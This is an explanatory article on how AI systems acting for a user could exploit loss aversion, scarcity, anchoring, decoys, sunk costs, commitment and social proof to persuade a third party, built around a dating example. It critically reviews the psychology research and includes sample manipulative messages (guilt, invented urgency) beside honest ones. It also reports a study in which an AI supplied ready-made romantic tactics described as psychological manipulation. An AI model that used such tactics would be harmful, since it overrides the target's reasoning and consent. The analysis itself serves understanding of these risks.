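# How AI systems can exploit loss aversion and other cognitive biases to persuade people on a user's behalf

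## What it means for an AI to persuade someone on a user's behalf

AI persuasion on a user's behalf means using an AI system to influence another person to get something the user wants, such as a job interview, a cheaper lease or a vote. For example, Rob has met Nadia twice through friends and would like to see her again, so he asks an AI system, "Help me get a date with Nadia."

Rob is the *user*, the person whose goal the system serves. Nadia is the *target*, the person the system tries to influence. Rob's request leaves out her interests. Whether she would like a date or would rather have a quiet month, it matters to her that she decides based on true information and knows whom she is dealing with. The request itself is fine. People often ask friends what to text, and if Nadia would enjoy the evening, a good message benefits them both. But Rob's instruction makes a yes the only measure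 of success, whether or not a yes is good for her.

Researchers who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) use different terms for the same arrangement. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) describe a principal, an agent and a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the principal's. They point out that most standard tests of agents have no counterparty, so helping whoever is in the conversation always counts as right. Their own test includes one. In one example, a system sells a used car for its owner while a buyer tries to find out the lowest price the owner will accept. The test defines six kinds of failure, such as revealing that price or giving way to an ultimatum, but misleading the buyer is not among them. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its customers. From that position the counterparty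 looks mainly like a threat, whereas in Rob's case the counterparty is the one who needs protection.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, gives the target somewhat more protection. Claude acts for its principals, but in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. This covers Nadia if Claude writes to her directly, but it is less clear whether it covers her if Claude drafts a message for Rob to send. The document's honesty rules apply only to Claude's own assertions. Whether Claude may help a user manipulate somebody else falls under the rules on avoiding harm, which mostly require Claude to weigh the harms against the benefits.

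### Three degrees of involvement

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gave this field its basic definition: communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to accomplish that person's goals. The goals it lists include appearing attractive. Such systems differ in autonomy, from suggested replies that the sender can ignore to software that converses with hardly any input. The paper names online dating conversations as something people might one day hand over to AI.

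The system can advise Rob on what to do and leave the wording to him. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who used AI this way. Participants generally disliked AI wording in close relationships and took only general direction from the AI. One man, given the pseudonym Jimmy, said he had never been good at picking up hints, so he "kept asking AI what my next move should be". He credits the advice with his current relationship. Wan and Hwang interviewed only senders, not recipients such as Jimmy's girlfriend.

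The system can draft messages for Rob to send. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that groups and summarises chats without exposing individual ones. In one group, the system had supplied ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, specifying which emoji to use and how many hours to wait. It also gave estimates of the odds and tactics described in the summary as psychological manipulation. Users sent the messages largely unchanged and came back for more. Severe cases of users handing over personal decisions and actions were rare, making up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But Sharma and colleagues did not count manipulated recipients, and they filtered out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study cannot show how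 often people in Nadia's position are manipulated.

The system can also conduct the conversation itself, so that Nadia's replies go to a machine. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that dating platforms are now moving from drafting messages towards this. It analyses a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, who saw mock-ups of an agent that would message their matches for them. The survey asked how they would feel about the agent talking to a potential partner while they were away, and how they would feel if someone else's agent replied to them. Of those surveyed, 40.7% were warmer towards using their own agent than towards engaging with another person's, while 2.1% leaned the other way. In one group, about a quarter of the sample, 98% would try or might try having an agent, but only 10% would fully engage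 with one that contacted them. The respondents were judging mock-ups rather than a working product, two of the four authors work at a company rather than a university, and the two questions differed in wording as well as in role. But wording is unlikely to explain all of a nineteen-to-one difference, so many people who would happily use such an agent would probably rather not deal with someone else's.

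The more the AI system does, the fewer chances Rob has to stop a message he would be ashamed of. If it only advises him, he can reject a bad idea that goes against his own sense of how to talk to someone. If it writes a draft, he can still delete it. If it holds the conversation alone, he may read the exchange only afterwards or not at all.

Nadia's knowledge changes as well. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already treats what the third party knows as important. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that if an agent discloses whom it represents and has authority to agree, the third party's contract is with that principal. If the agent doesn't disclose that it represents someone, the third party can hold the agent itself to the bargain, since it is the only party she knows about. Although a date is not a contract, Nadia is also deciding about a particular person, and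 she may well decide differently if she learns that this person didn't write the funny, attentive messages.

### The better-studied case

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the user is also the target. A chatbot tries to change the opinion or choice of the person talking to it. One definition also assumes this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier researchers for whom AI persuasion means that a system changes what its own users believe. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the common design, with a chatbot that steers the person it is advising. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), the best evidence on persuasiveness comes from studies that pay people to talk to a chatbot and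 then measure whether their views have shifted. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), which describes the Fledge.Love data, says that evidence on dating platforms is scarcest for people who receive machine-generated messages.

The analysis by El-Sayed and colleagues covers part of Rob's case. It includes systems that talk to people directly and text that one person can use verbatim on another. It leaves out general information about how to persuade, which is close to what an adviser gives.

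Results from the two-person case could overstate or understate how much influence Rob's system has. They could overstate it because a paid participant reads to the end, whereas Nadia can leave a message unopened, and Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. But the results could also understate it, because a participant talks with a chatbot, while Nadia may think she is reading Rob's own words and trust the text as much as she trusts him.

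The system's source of information also differs. In an experiment, the system can learn about the target from the target. Rob's system starts with Rob's description of Nadia, which may be hopeful, resentful or incomplete. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies how assistants handle claims they cannot verify, and notes that an assistant that acts on such a claim exposes its response to the consequences of the claim being mistaken or deceptive. If Rob writes that Nadia "likes it when men are persistent" and he is wrong, Nadia bears those consequences.

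### Biases, models, prompts and training

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from some stated standard of good reasoning. If Nadia turns Rob down because she finds him dull, she is acting on a preference, which doesn't depart from any such standard. Random errors aren't biases either, and a persuader can't exploit them because nobody can predict which way they will go. Loss aversion is predictable, since it means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. "We could catch the exhibition on Friday" and "Friday's your last chance, you'd miss it" can describe the same outing, but someone who is loss-averse may feel more pull from the second.

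Rob's system runs on a *large language model*, a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and then train further to follow instructions. The model has probably learned nothing about Nadia unless she is a public figure. It works from the text it is given, which includes Rob's request, the messages he pastes in, and perhaps search results.

Some of that text comes from neither of them. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company behind a product puts before the conversation, often hidden from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. A dating company could use one to tell the model to aim for as many replies as possible, or to forbid it to invent deadlines, and Rob might never find out which.

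Goals can also enter a system through *reinforcement learning*, training that makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher score. Sharma and colleagues describe a common version in which developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. This rewards answers that please the person reading them in the chat, and Nadia is not in the chat. A developer could instead score a dating agent on whether targets agree to meet. Her reaction would then count in training, but only as a result for the agent to obtain.

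The system can pursue these goals through *rational persuasion*, which gives people relevant facts and reasons they can inspect and reject, or through *manipulation*, which bypasses or impairs their reasoning. "The Thai place you mentioned has reopened, want to try it?" gives Nadia a reason. "I suppose I'm not worth an hour of your time" makes her feel guilty, and she may agree just to relieve the guilt. This is a working distinction, since philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice because one conversation often contains both. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

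### From a bias to a yes

Even though people have biases, five things have to happen before an AI can use them to get Nadia to say yes, and each can fail.

1. The bias exists. People must really lean the predicted way in decisions like this one. A tendency that researchers found in gambles over small sums of money may be weak or absent when the question is whether to spend Friday evening with Rob.
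2. The system estimates how strongly the bias affects this person. An average over thousands of strangers says little about Nadia, and the system may have only a few of her messages and Rob's opinion to go on. There is some reason to distrust its guesses. Where Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion most often concerned the mental states of third parties, with verdicts such as "he is clearly a narcissist" about someone who was not there to object.
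3. The system picks a message. A correct estimate still has to become words that sound like Rob and suit the moment. A line about what she would miss can easily come across as pushy.
4. The system observes the reply. If it is conducting the conversation it sees everything Nadia writes. If it is advising or drafting, it sees what Rob chooses to report, and he may leave out the part where she mentioned an ex. Silence is worse, since it could mean no, or a busy week.
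5. The system adjusts. El-Sayed and colleagues count this among the features that set generative AI apart from older means of persuasion: because the exchange runs both ways, a system can change its manipulation strategy in real time. But a few replies are very little to learn from. If Nadia says yes after a message about what she would miss, she may have been going to say yes anyway, and the system will have learned something false about her.

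A break in the chain does not protect the target. A system that completely misunderstands Nadia won't get Rob a date, but it can still send her six messages designed to make her feel guilty.

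## Loss aversion: the theory, the measurements and its use in messages

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Prospect theory* (1979) as an alternative to expected utility theory, in which people judge an option by how well off each outcome would leave them, weighted by its probability. The paper described choices that don't fit that model. For example, people gave extra weight to outcomes that were certain, which made them avoid risk when they could have a sure gain and take risks when they faced a sure loss.

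In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, the state of affairs they treat as neutral. This is often what they have now, but it can also be what they expected. Someone who was counting on a $500 bonus and gets $300 may see it as a $200 loss. A persuader may be able to use this, because words can sometimes change a person's reference point.

### The value function

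Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a formula for the value v that a person attaches to an outcome x, where x is the distance from the reference point:

v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

The exponent a is usually a little below 1, which makes each extra dollar count for slightly less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), multiplies only losses, so a person with a lambda of 2 feels a loss of $100 twice as strongly as a gain of $100. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for a and 2.25 for lambda.

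Suppose someone offers Nadia a coin toss in which she wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, for an average gain of $25. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she only has to compare the value of the win with the value of the loss. The win counts for about 82 (150^0.88), and the loss counts for about 57.5 (100^0.88) times her lambda. The two are equal when lambda is about 1.43. She refuses the toss if her lambda is 2.25, because the loss then counts for 129, and accepts if it is 1.31, because the loss then counts for 75.

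This calculation leaves out *probability weighting*, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of it would lower the break-even lambda to about 1.32. Both decisions would stay the same, though the person with a lambda of 1.31 would only just accept.

### How loss-averse people are

The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, they chose between gambles and sure sums, and were paid a flat fee whatever they chose. In one of the simpler problems, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202. The lambda this implies depends on the value curve the researcher assumes. If value rises in a straight line (a = 1), lambda is 2.02. If a = 0.88, it is 1.86.

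*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates of lambda from 150 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The resulting mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary far more. Those listed in the paper's 2021 working version range from 0.04 to over 23, with a median of about 1.7.

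*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) used stricter inclusion criteria. It covered only published experiments on gambles that mix a gain with a loss, and only those for which the original choice data were available. It fitted the same model to all the data instead of accepting each article's own estimate, which gave 19 estimates with an average lambda of 1.31. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) points out that only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

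A person with Brown and colleagues' average lambda would refuse Nadia's coin toss, but a person with Walasek and colleagues' average would accept it. Walasek and colleagues refitted the raw choices, which removes differences that come only from how each team modelled its data. That is a reason to prefer their estimate of 1.31 for gambles over money, though it rests on far fewer experiments. Brown and colleagues also describe an earlier meta-analysis of how consumers choose between brands, a more everyday decision than a coin toss, which put lambda at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

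About half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' collection used university populations, and students may not be typical of the public. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran surveys with real payments on representative samples totalling 3,000 American adults. The researchers offered 1,000 participants a coin toss to win $10 or lose $12, which loses money on average. Sixty per cent took it, compared with 28% of a sample of students in Pittsburgh. A panel of experts had guessed the students' figure almost exactly and expected the general public to behave the same way.

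Chapman and colleagues then estimated each person's lambda using software that chose each question based on the earlier answers. Across the three surveys, between 47% and 57% of people had a lambda below 1, meaning they gave a loss less weight than an equal gain. Chapman and colleagues call these people *loss tolerant*. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because 90% of the main sample were cautious about risk in the model's terms. Chapman and colleagues also tested whether people tolerated losses because the researchers had given them the points they were risking, so they couldn't lose their own money. A model built on that explanation fitted the choices very poorly.

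Loss-tolerant people are also vulnerable to persuaders. They reported more recent gambling and more financial shocks, and loss tolerance was most common among people who scored low on reasoning tests. Chapman and colleagues suggest that loss aversion can protect people from financial products that exploit overoptimism. People without that protection may be easily tempted by a large prize, even if warnings about losses have little effect on them.

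A person's lambda is also only moderately stable. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same people again about six months later, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place in the ranking. They classed 71% of the people who had first been loss tolerant as loss tolerant again. Even if a system obtained a good estimate of Nadia's lambda in spring, that estimate would be rather less accurate by autumn.

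### Whether the bias exists

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains do. In the Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal argues that shoppers do not react more to price rises than to price cuts, and that people do not rate the pain of losing $10 as stronger than the pleasure of gaining it. He accepts that large losses can matter more than large gains but denies that this is a bias. If losing $10,000 would cost you your home and winning it would buy you an extra holiday, you are right to worry more about the loss. This objection would hold even if every measured lambda were above 1, because a cognitive bias has to depart from some standard of good reasoning.

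The critics also offer inertia as an explanation for much of the older evidence. Summarizing Gal and Rucker's case in *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) notes that people may simply stay with what they have. In many experiments, refusing the bet means leaving things as they are, so both inertia and loss aversion would lead people to refuse. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, show how much can depend on whether refusing is the status quo. When asked whether they would play a bet that could win them $2,000 or lose them $500, 45% of people said yes. When the same bet was offered beside "$0 with certainty", 78% chose it, although turning down the bet and taking $0 leave a person with the same money.

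Gal and Rucker's article drew several replies. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, thought its conclusion was overstated but its overall message was worthwhile. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also titled *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, questioned the assumption that the status quo is a neutral point and suggested that people may use several reference points at once.

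Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues gave the reply with the most data in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), for which they surveyed 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one sample, 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Mrkva and colleagues found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience. It was stronger among older people and weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing. Buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for example, were less loss-averse about fuel economy but no less loss-averse about comfort.

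Mrkva and colleagues explain this pattern by saying that people often work out what something is worth to them only when somebody asks. Someone who might lose a thing thinks first of its good points, while someone who might buy it thinks first of other uses for the money, and both give more weight to whatever comes to mind first. Someone who already knows what fuel economy is worth to them has less to work out. If this is right, Nadia would be most open to a message about loss when she hasn't decided what an evening with Rob is worth to her, which is probably the case on a first date.

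Zeif and Yechiam reran the same tasks and traced much of the result to the tasks' design. In one task, every investment could win $100, and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Because no loss was bigger than the gain, the task could barely detect loss tolerance, and random answers would give an average lambda of about 3.5. Only 23% of people accepted an even bet in the original list of small coin tosses, but 51% did when the list included losses both above and below the gain, in random order. The average lambda in that second version was 0.92. Loss aversion reappeared slightly when the losses averaged $40 (lambda 1.16) and more clearly at $100 (1.54). They found no link between loss aversion and age.

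A similar dispute concerns whether lambda depends on the other bets a person sees. Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make measured loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses on offer. André and De Langhe (2021) argue that the results are not evidence that loss aversion disappeared or reversed. A rejoinder, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, defends the original finding and adds that lambda is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

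So loss aversion over large sums is probably real, but weaker than the estimate of 2.25. For small sums, much of the measured effect may come from how researchers ask their questions. It is unclear whether people would treat a Friday evening with Rob more like a large sum or a small one.

### Giving up something you have

Nadia would be trading a free evening for a date, not betting on a coin toss. The closest laboratory result is the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to acquire it. Mrkva and colleagues measured it with a metal model car. They gave each person the car and asked at which prices they would sell it, and at another point in the interview they asked at which prices the person would buy it. Dividing the lowest selling price by the highest buying price gives a lambda, so somebody who would sell for €6 and buy for €4 gets 1.5.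 The interviewers picked one price at random and carried out the deal, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

Loss aversion is the classic explanation, since the seller loses a car and the buyer gains one. But there are other explanations besides inertia, including a dislike of getting a bad deal. If loss aversion caused both the endowment effect and the refusal of gambles, people who show more of one should show more of the other. Mrkva and colleagues found a strong link. Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak one, and suspect that similar wording in the original tasks helped to create the link. Chapman and colleagues found that most of their respondents showed an endowment effect, but its size was unrelated to any of their measures of loss aversion.

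This makes loss aversion hard to exploit as a single trait. A system that knows Nadia turns down bets could infer little about how she feels about giving up a quiet evening, and perhaps nothing about how she would react to a warning that she will miss out. Estimating one person's lambda from their messages is even harder.

### How wording can move the reference point

Here are two invitations to the same date.

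- Gain frame: "Come on Friday and you'll hear the band play in the garden."
- Loss frame: "If you don't come on Friday, you'll miss the band in the garden."

Both messages are true and describe the same evening. In the gain frame, Nadia's reference point is her ordinary Friday at home, and the date would add something to it. The loss frame is meant to get her to imagine that she is already going, so that staying at home would be a loss.

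The value function predicts how much this could matter. D is the benefit of the date and Q is the benefit of a quiet evening. If Nadia starts from the quiet evening, going means gaining D and losing Q, so she goes only if D^a is greater than λQ^a. If she starts from the date, staying in means losing D and gaining Q, so she goes whenever λD^a is greater than Q^a. The table shows how large D has to be, as a multiple of Q, before she says yes, using a = 0.88.

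| Lambda | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.31 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

If Nadia's loss-aversion coefficient is 2.25, the loss frame could get her to go out for an evening worth less than half of what she gives up, which Rob would count as a success. At 1.31, the wording matters only when the two evenings are fairly close in value, and at 1 it makes no difference. Below 1, the loss frame makes her less likely to come. If Chapman and colleagues' results for gambles also held for invitations, the loss frame would make about half of American adults less likely to accept.

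These numbers come from applying a formula for money to something nobody has given a monetary value, and they depend on the message moving the reference point. Prospect theory is least helpful on whether it will. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into a *framing* phase, in which a person forms a picture of the options, and a *valuation* phase, in which they assess that picture. The formula covers only valuation, and Tversky and Kahneman write that no formal theory of framing is available. Nadia may read that she will miss the band but still treat staying on her sofa as the neutral point, in which case Rob's message has only informed her that there is a band. If Higgins and Liberman are right that people can hold several reference points, she may also compare Friday with the dull party she went to last week.

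### From gambles to messages

The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen tested more directly whether loss aversion carries over from gambles to messages. In their meta-analyses, they pooled experiments that compared gain-framed appeals with loss-framed ones and found a small average difference in persuasiveness. Gal goes further and writes that loss-framed messages are no more persuasive than gain-framed ones. If losses counted about twice as much as gains in a message, as they do in the formula at 2.25, the advantage of loss frames should be large and easy to find.

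A small average effect could have two explanations. Perhaps the frame hardly affects anyone, because most readers keep their own reference point or because the evening matters too little. Or perhaps it affects many people, attracting the loss-averse and putting off the loss-tolerant, and the effects cancel out. An AI system that could tell these two groups apart would gain a lot in the second case and almost nothing in the first. To find out which explanation is right, an experiment could measure each person's lambda and then assign the frames at random. It would be surprising if lambda predicted reactions to an invitation very well, since people's answers to gambles only weakly predict even the endowment effect.

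A loss-framed message can also come across as pushy, which a coin toss can't. The formula has no term for Nadia's opinion of Rob.

None of this evidence concerns an AI system acting for a user. In the studies of gambles and prices, people made choices for themselves, and nobody was trying to persuade them. Framing experiments come closer to Rob's case, but they compare messages written in advance for many readers. Some companion apps already send fear-of-missing-out messages, but they send them to their own users.

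### A formal model of exploiting biases

*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) uses prospect theory to design a system that misleads people. A defender spreads limited resources over a set of places, which determines how rewarding each place is. A human adversary moves from place to place and judges the rewards with the biases that prospect theory describes. The defender wants the adversary to end up with as little reward as possible, and so arranges the options to make a poor one look better than it is, without lying or sending any message.

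In an example from Wu and colleagues, a person chooses between two actions, each of which leads by chance to one of several rewards. One action is worth 2.3 on average and the other 2.5. Wu and colleagues applied the value function with a = 0.88 to each reward, and a weighting formula like Tversky and Kahneman's to each probability. To the person, the first action then looks worth 2.07 and the second only 1.86, so they prefer the action with the lower average reward.

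The reversal in this example comes from the bend in the value curve and from probability weighting. Loss aversion doesn't contribute, because every reward is positive and so lambda never enters the calculation. A system could therefore exploit the bend and the weighting in somebody who isn't loss-averse.

The biases also change behaviour less than you would expect from the word "prefers". In Wu and colleagues' model, people choose each action with a probability proportional to how good it looks to them, which gives the worse option a 53% chance. Someone who saw the true values and chose by the same rule would pick it 48% of the time, so the biases make that choice more likely by about five percentage points.

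Wu and colleagues then simulated a criminal moving between 35 intersections in San Francisco, using real crime counts, and had a program allocate 400 hours of police patrols. The program had to keep the criminal's chance of reaching any of three sensitive intersections below 30%, and it reduced that chance to 19%. The simulated criminal had the same biases the program assumed. Wu and colleagues don't compare the result with a patrol plan that ignores the biases, so it is unclear how much accounting for them helped. The criminal also never learns from a bad choice, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

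## Other biases a persuader can use

In Wu and colleagues' worked example, people preferred the worse option even though loss aversion played no part. A persuader can use many other biases. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) write in *BIASeD* that researchers have identified about 200, and they pick out 20 that they think matter most for the design of AI systems. Marketers tend to work from a shorter list, the six principles that the psychologist Robert Cialdini named in his book *Influence*: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Harry Brignull, a designer who collects examples of manipulative web pages, notes in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* that Cialdini called them "weapons of influence".

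Nearly all the evidence on these biases comes from shops, governments and researchers who gave strangers fixed messages or choices. No AI system did the persuading in those experiments, and almost nobody was being asked on a date.

Many of the results below are *standardised differences*. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If a persuasive message has no effect, a random person who saw it will score higher than a random person who didn't 50% of the time. This rises to about 58% when the standardised difference is 0.3, 64% when it is 0.5, and 71% when it is 0.8.

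### Value: scarcity, anchors and decoys

People tend to want things more when they think the supply is running out. In a 1975 experiment that Deceptive Design describes, students rated cookies from a jar of either ten or two, and found them more desirable when there were two. Ratings were higher still when students saw someone replace a jar of ten with a jar of two.

Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled 131 studies and found that scarcity increased people's intention to buy, with an effect size of 0.31. Experiences, such as concerts and holidays, are the closest thing in their data to a date. For experiences, the effect was 0.60 when the seller had limited the supply and 0.21 when other customers were using it up, but the 0.60 figure comes from only 836 people.

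The results on intentions also don't show whether people would actually buy, and 178 of the 193 came from hypothetical scarcity. Dissertations found about the same average effect as journal articles, so the effect probably isn't just due to journals preferring positive results. But restricting the supply of practical products didn't increase people's intention to buy them. Nadia may well find a spare ticket for a band she likes more attractive if it's the only one than if it's one of fifty, but these studies don't show whether Rob would seem more attractive if he pretended to be busy.

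*Anchoring* is the pull of a number on a later estimate. The Many Labs project, which reran well-known experiments in dozens of laboratories, asked people to estimate daily births in the United States. People who first considered whether the number was above 100 guessed about 3,200 on average, while people who first considered whether it was below 50,000 guessed about 26,700. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 and finds that it stays large after correcting for publication bias.

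The anchoring effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random, when it concerns a different quantity, when people merely happen to see it, or when they have an incentive to be accurate. It may also be less dependable for prices. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and reports weaker and less consistent effects in the later studies than in the early ones. Warning people may not help much. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a replication that found evidence against the idea that forewarning changes how people adjust from an anchor they came up with themselves.

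An AI system would also struggle to tell whether Nadia is unusually easy to anchor. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that such measurements are too noisy to trust. Rob's invitation also hardly needs a number. Anchoring would be far more useful to someone negotiating a lease, whose system could open by offering a very low rent.

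A *decoy* is an option that is clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another, which makes the first alternative look good. Deceptive Design describes a study in which the behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered students subscriptions to *The Economist*. When they could choose between web access for $59 and print and web together for $125, 32 out of 100 chose print and web. When he added a print-only option, also for $125, nobody chose it, but 84 out of 100 chose print and web.

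Results like this depend heavily on how the options are presented. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no decoy effect when people could taste the drinks they were choosing between, or saw photographs of apartment views instead of ratings. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, had a journal review their plan before they ran the experiment. They found a robust effect with both numbers and graphs, though its strength varied with the type of display and the order of the options.

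The effect is much smaller outside the laboratory. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025), Devine, Goulding and colleagues analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain and found that inferior wines on the shelf shifted preferences between popular ones by roughly 1%. A field experiment on a flight-booking site, *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (2022), found no evidence of it. A 1% shift can be worth a lot of money to a supermarket, but it would be little help to Rob, who is trying to persuade one person.

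A decoy also mainly shifts choices between the options offered. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, finds that decoys reliably change how well an option does against its rival, but only weakly raise its share of all choices. So if Rob suggests dinner, a film and a six-hour hike, the hike might lead Nadia to pick dinner over the film, but it gives her no obvious reason to go out if she'd rather stay home.

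An invitation that uses scarcity might read, "Last ticket, and it'll be gone by tonight if you dither!" The honest version is "I've got one spare ticket and need to know by tonight. Would you like it?"

### Consistency: sunk costs and small requests

People often carry on with something because of what they have already put into it, even when they can't get any of it back. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 61 people to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, then learned that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more and couldn't return either ticket, but 54% chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer also found that theatre-goers who had paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months.

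*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results and found an average sunk-cost effect of about 0.50. Training in economics gave no significant protection against it. The effect faded with time when people only had to decide whether to use something they had paid for, but it was stronger after a long delay when finishing a project required more money. In a large field experiment in Zambia that Roth and colleagues discuss, however, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not consistently use it more.

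All of Roth and colleagues' results concern money, whereas Nadia would have spent time and attention on Rob. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated earlier experiments in which time had seemed to matter less than money. With 821 participants, one experiment confirmed the difference, but another found that lost time had an effect too. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), people doing mental arithmetic to keep imaginary projects alive were more willing to do another sum for a project they had already worked on. The two experiments had 36 and 89 participants, and earlier attempts to reproduce a sunk-cost effect for mental effort had failed. Three weeks of messages may therefore make Nadia somewhat more inclined to meet Rob, but nobody has measured by how much. She has also learned something about him from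 those messages, and it is reasonable for her to use that in deciding whether to meet him.

Arkes and Blumer thought that the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already invested in it, comes from not wanting to seem wasteful. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three experiments on that motive with 659 people and found evidence that waste affects how people evaluate their options. Roth and colleagues instead connect the sunk-cost effect to prospect theory. Giving up means accepting a loss, and people may take further risks to avoid that.

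Cialdini's principle of commitment is that once people have said or done something, they like to behave consistently with it. The best-known test uses the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which a persuader makes a small request first and a larger one later. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) phoned women in Palo Alto and asked some of them a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked the women to let a team of men go through their cupboards for two hours. Of those who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who hadn't had the earlier call.

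In their second experiment, different people made the two requests and the effect still appeared, so liking or trusting the first caller can't fully explain it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small may start to see themselves as people who agree. But their participants were 1960s Californians, nearly all of them women, as an article from Macmillan Learning points out, and later experiments have generally found much smaller effects. Unlike a stranger on the phone, Rob also has a relationship he could damage, because Nadia may notice that each favour leads to a bigger one.

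Nadia has said that she loves jazz. Telling her "You said you love jazz, so you can't say no to Friday" uses that remark to make refusing seem inconsistent, while "You said you love jazz. There's a concert on Friday, want to come?" uses it to suggest something she might enjoy.

### Social judgement: other people, favours, liking and authority

*Social proof* is the tendency to judge what is right or good by what other people do. In a trial with the British tax authority, researchers sent reminders to 100,000 people who hadn't paid a tax bill. Adding a sentence saying that nine out of ten people pay on time raised the share who paid within 23 days by 1.3 percentage points, compared with a reminder without such a sentence. A version that specified people in the UK, and added that the reader was in the very small minority who had not yet paid, raised it by 5.1 points. Deceptive Design mistakenly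 reports these gains as response rates.

The trial also offers evidence on loss aversion. One letter described what everyone gains from public services when people pay, and another described what everyone loses when people don't. Each raised the payment rate by 1.6 percentage points.

Social proof can also put people off. Barton and colleagues describe a "snob effect", in which people who want to stand out lose interest in a product as others buy it. A restaurant's popularity may make it a safe choice for a first date, but it's less clear that telling Nadia how many other women have enjoyed dating Rob would help persuade her.

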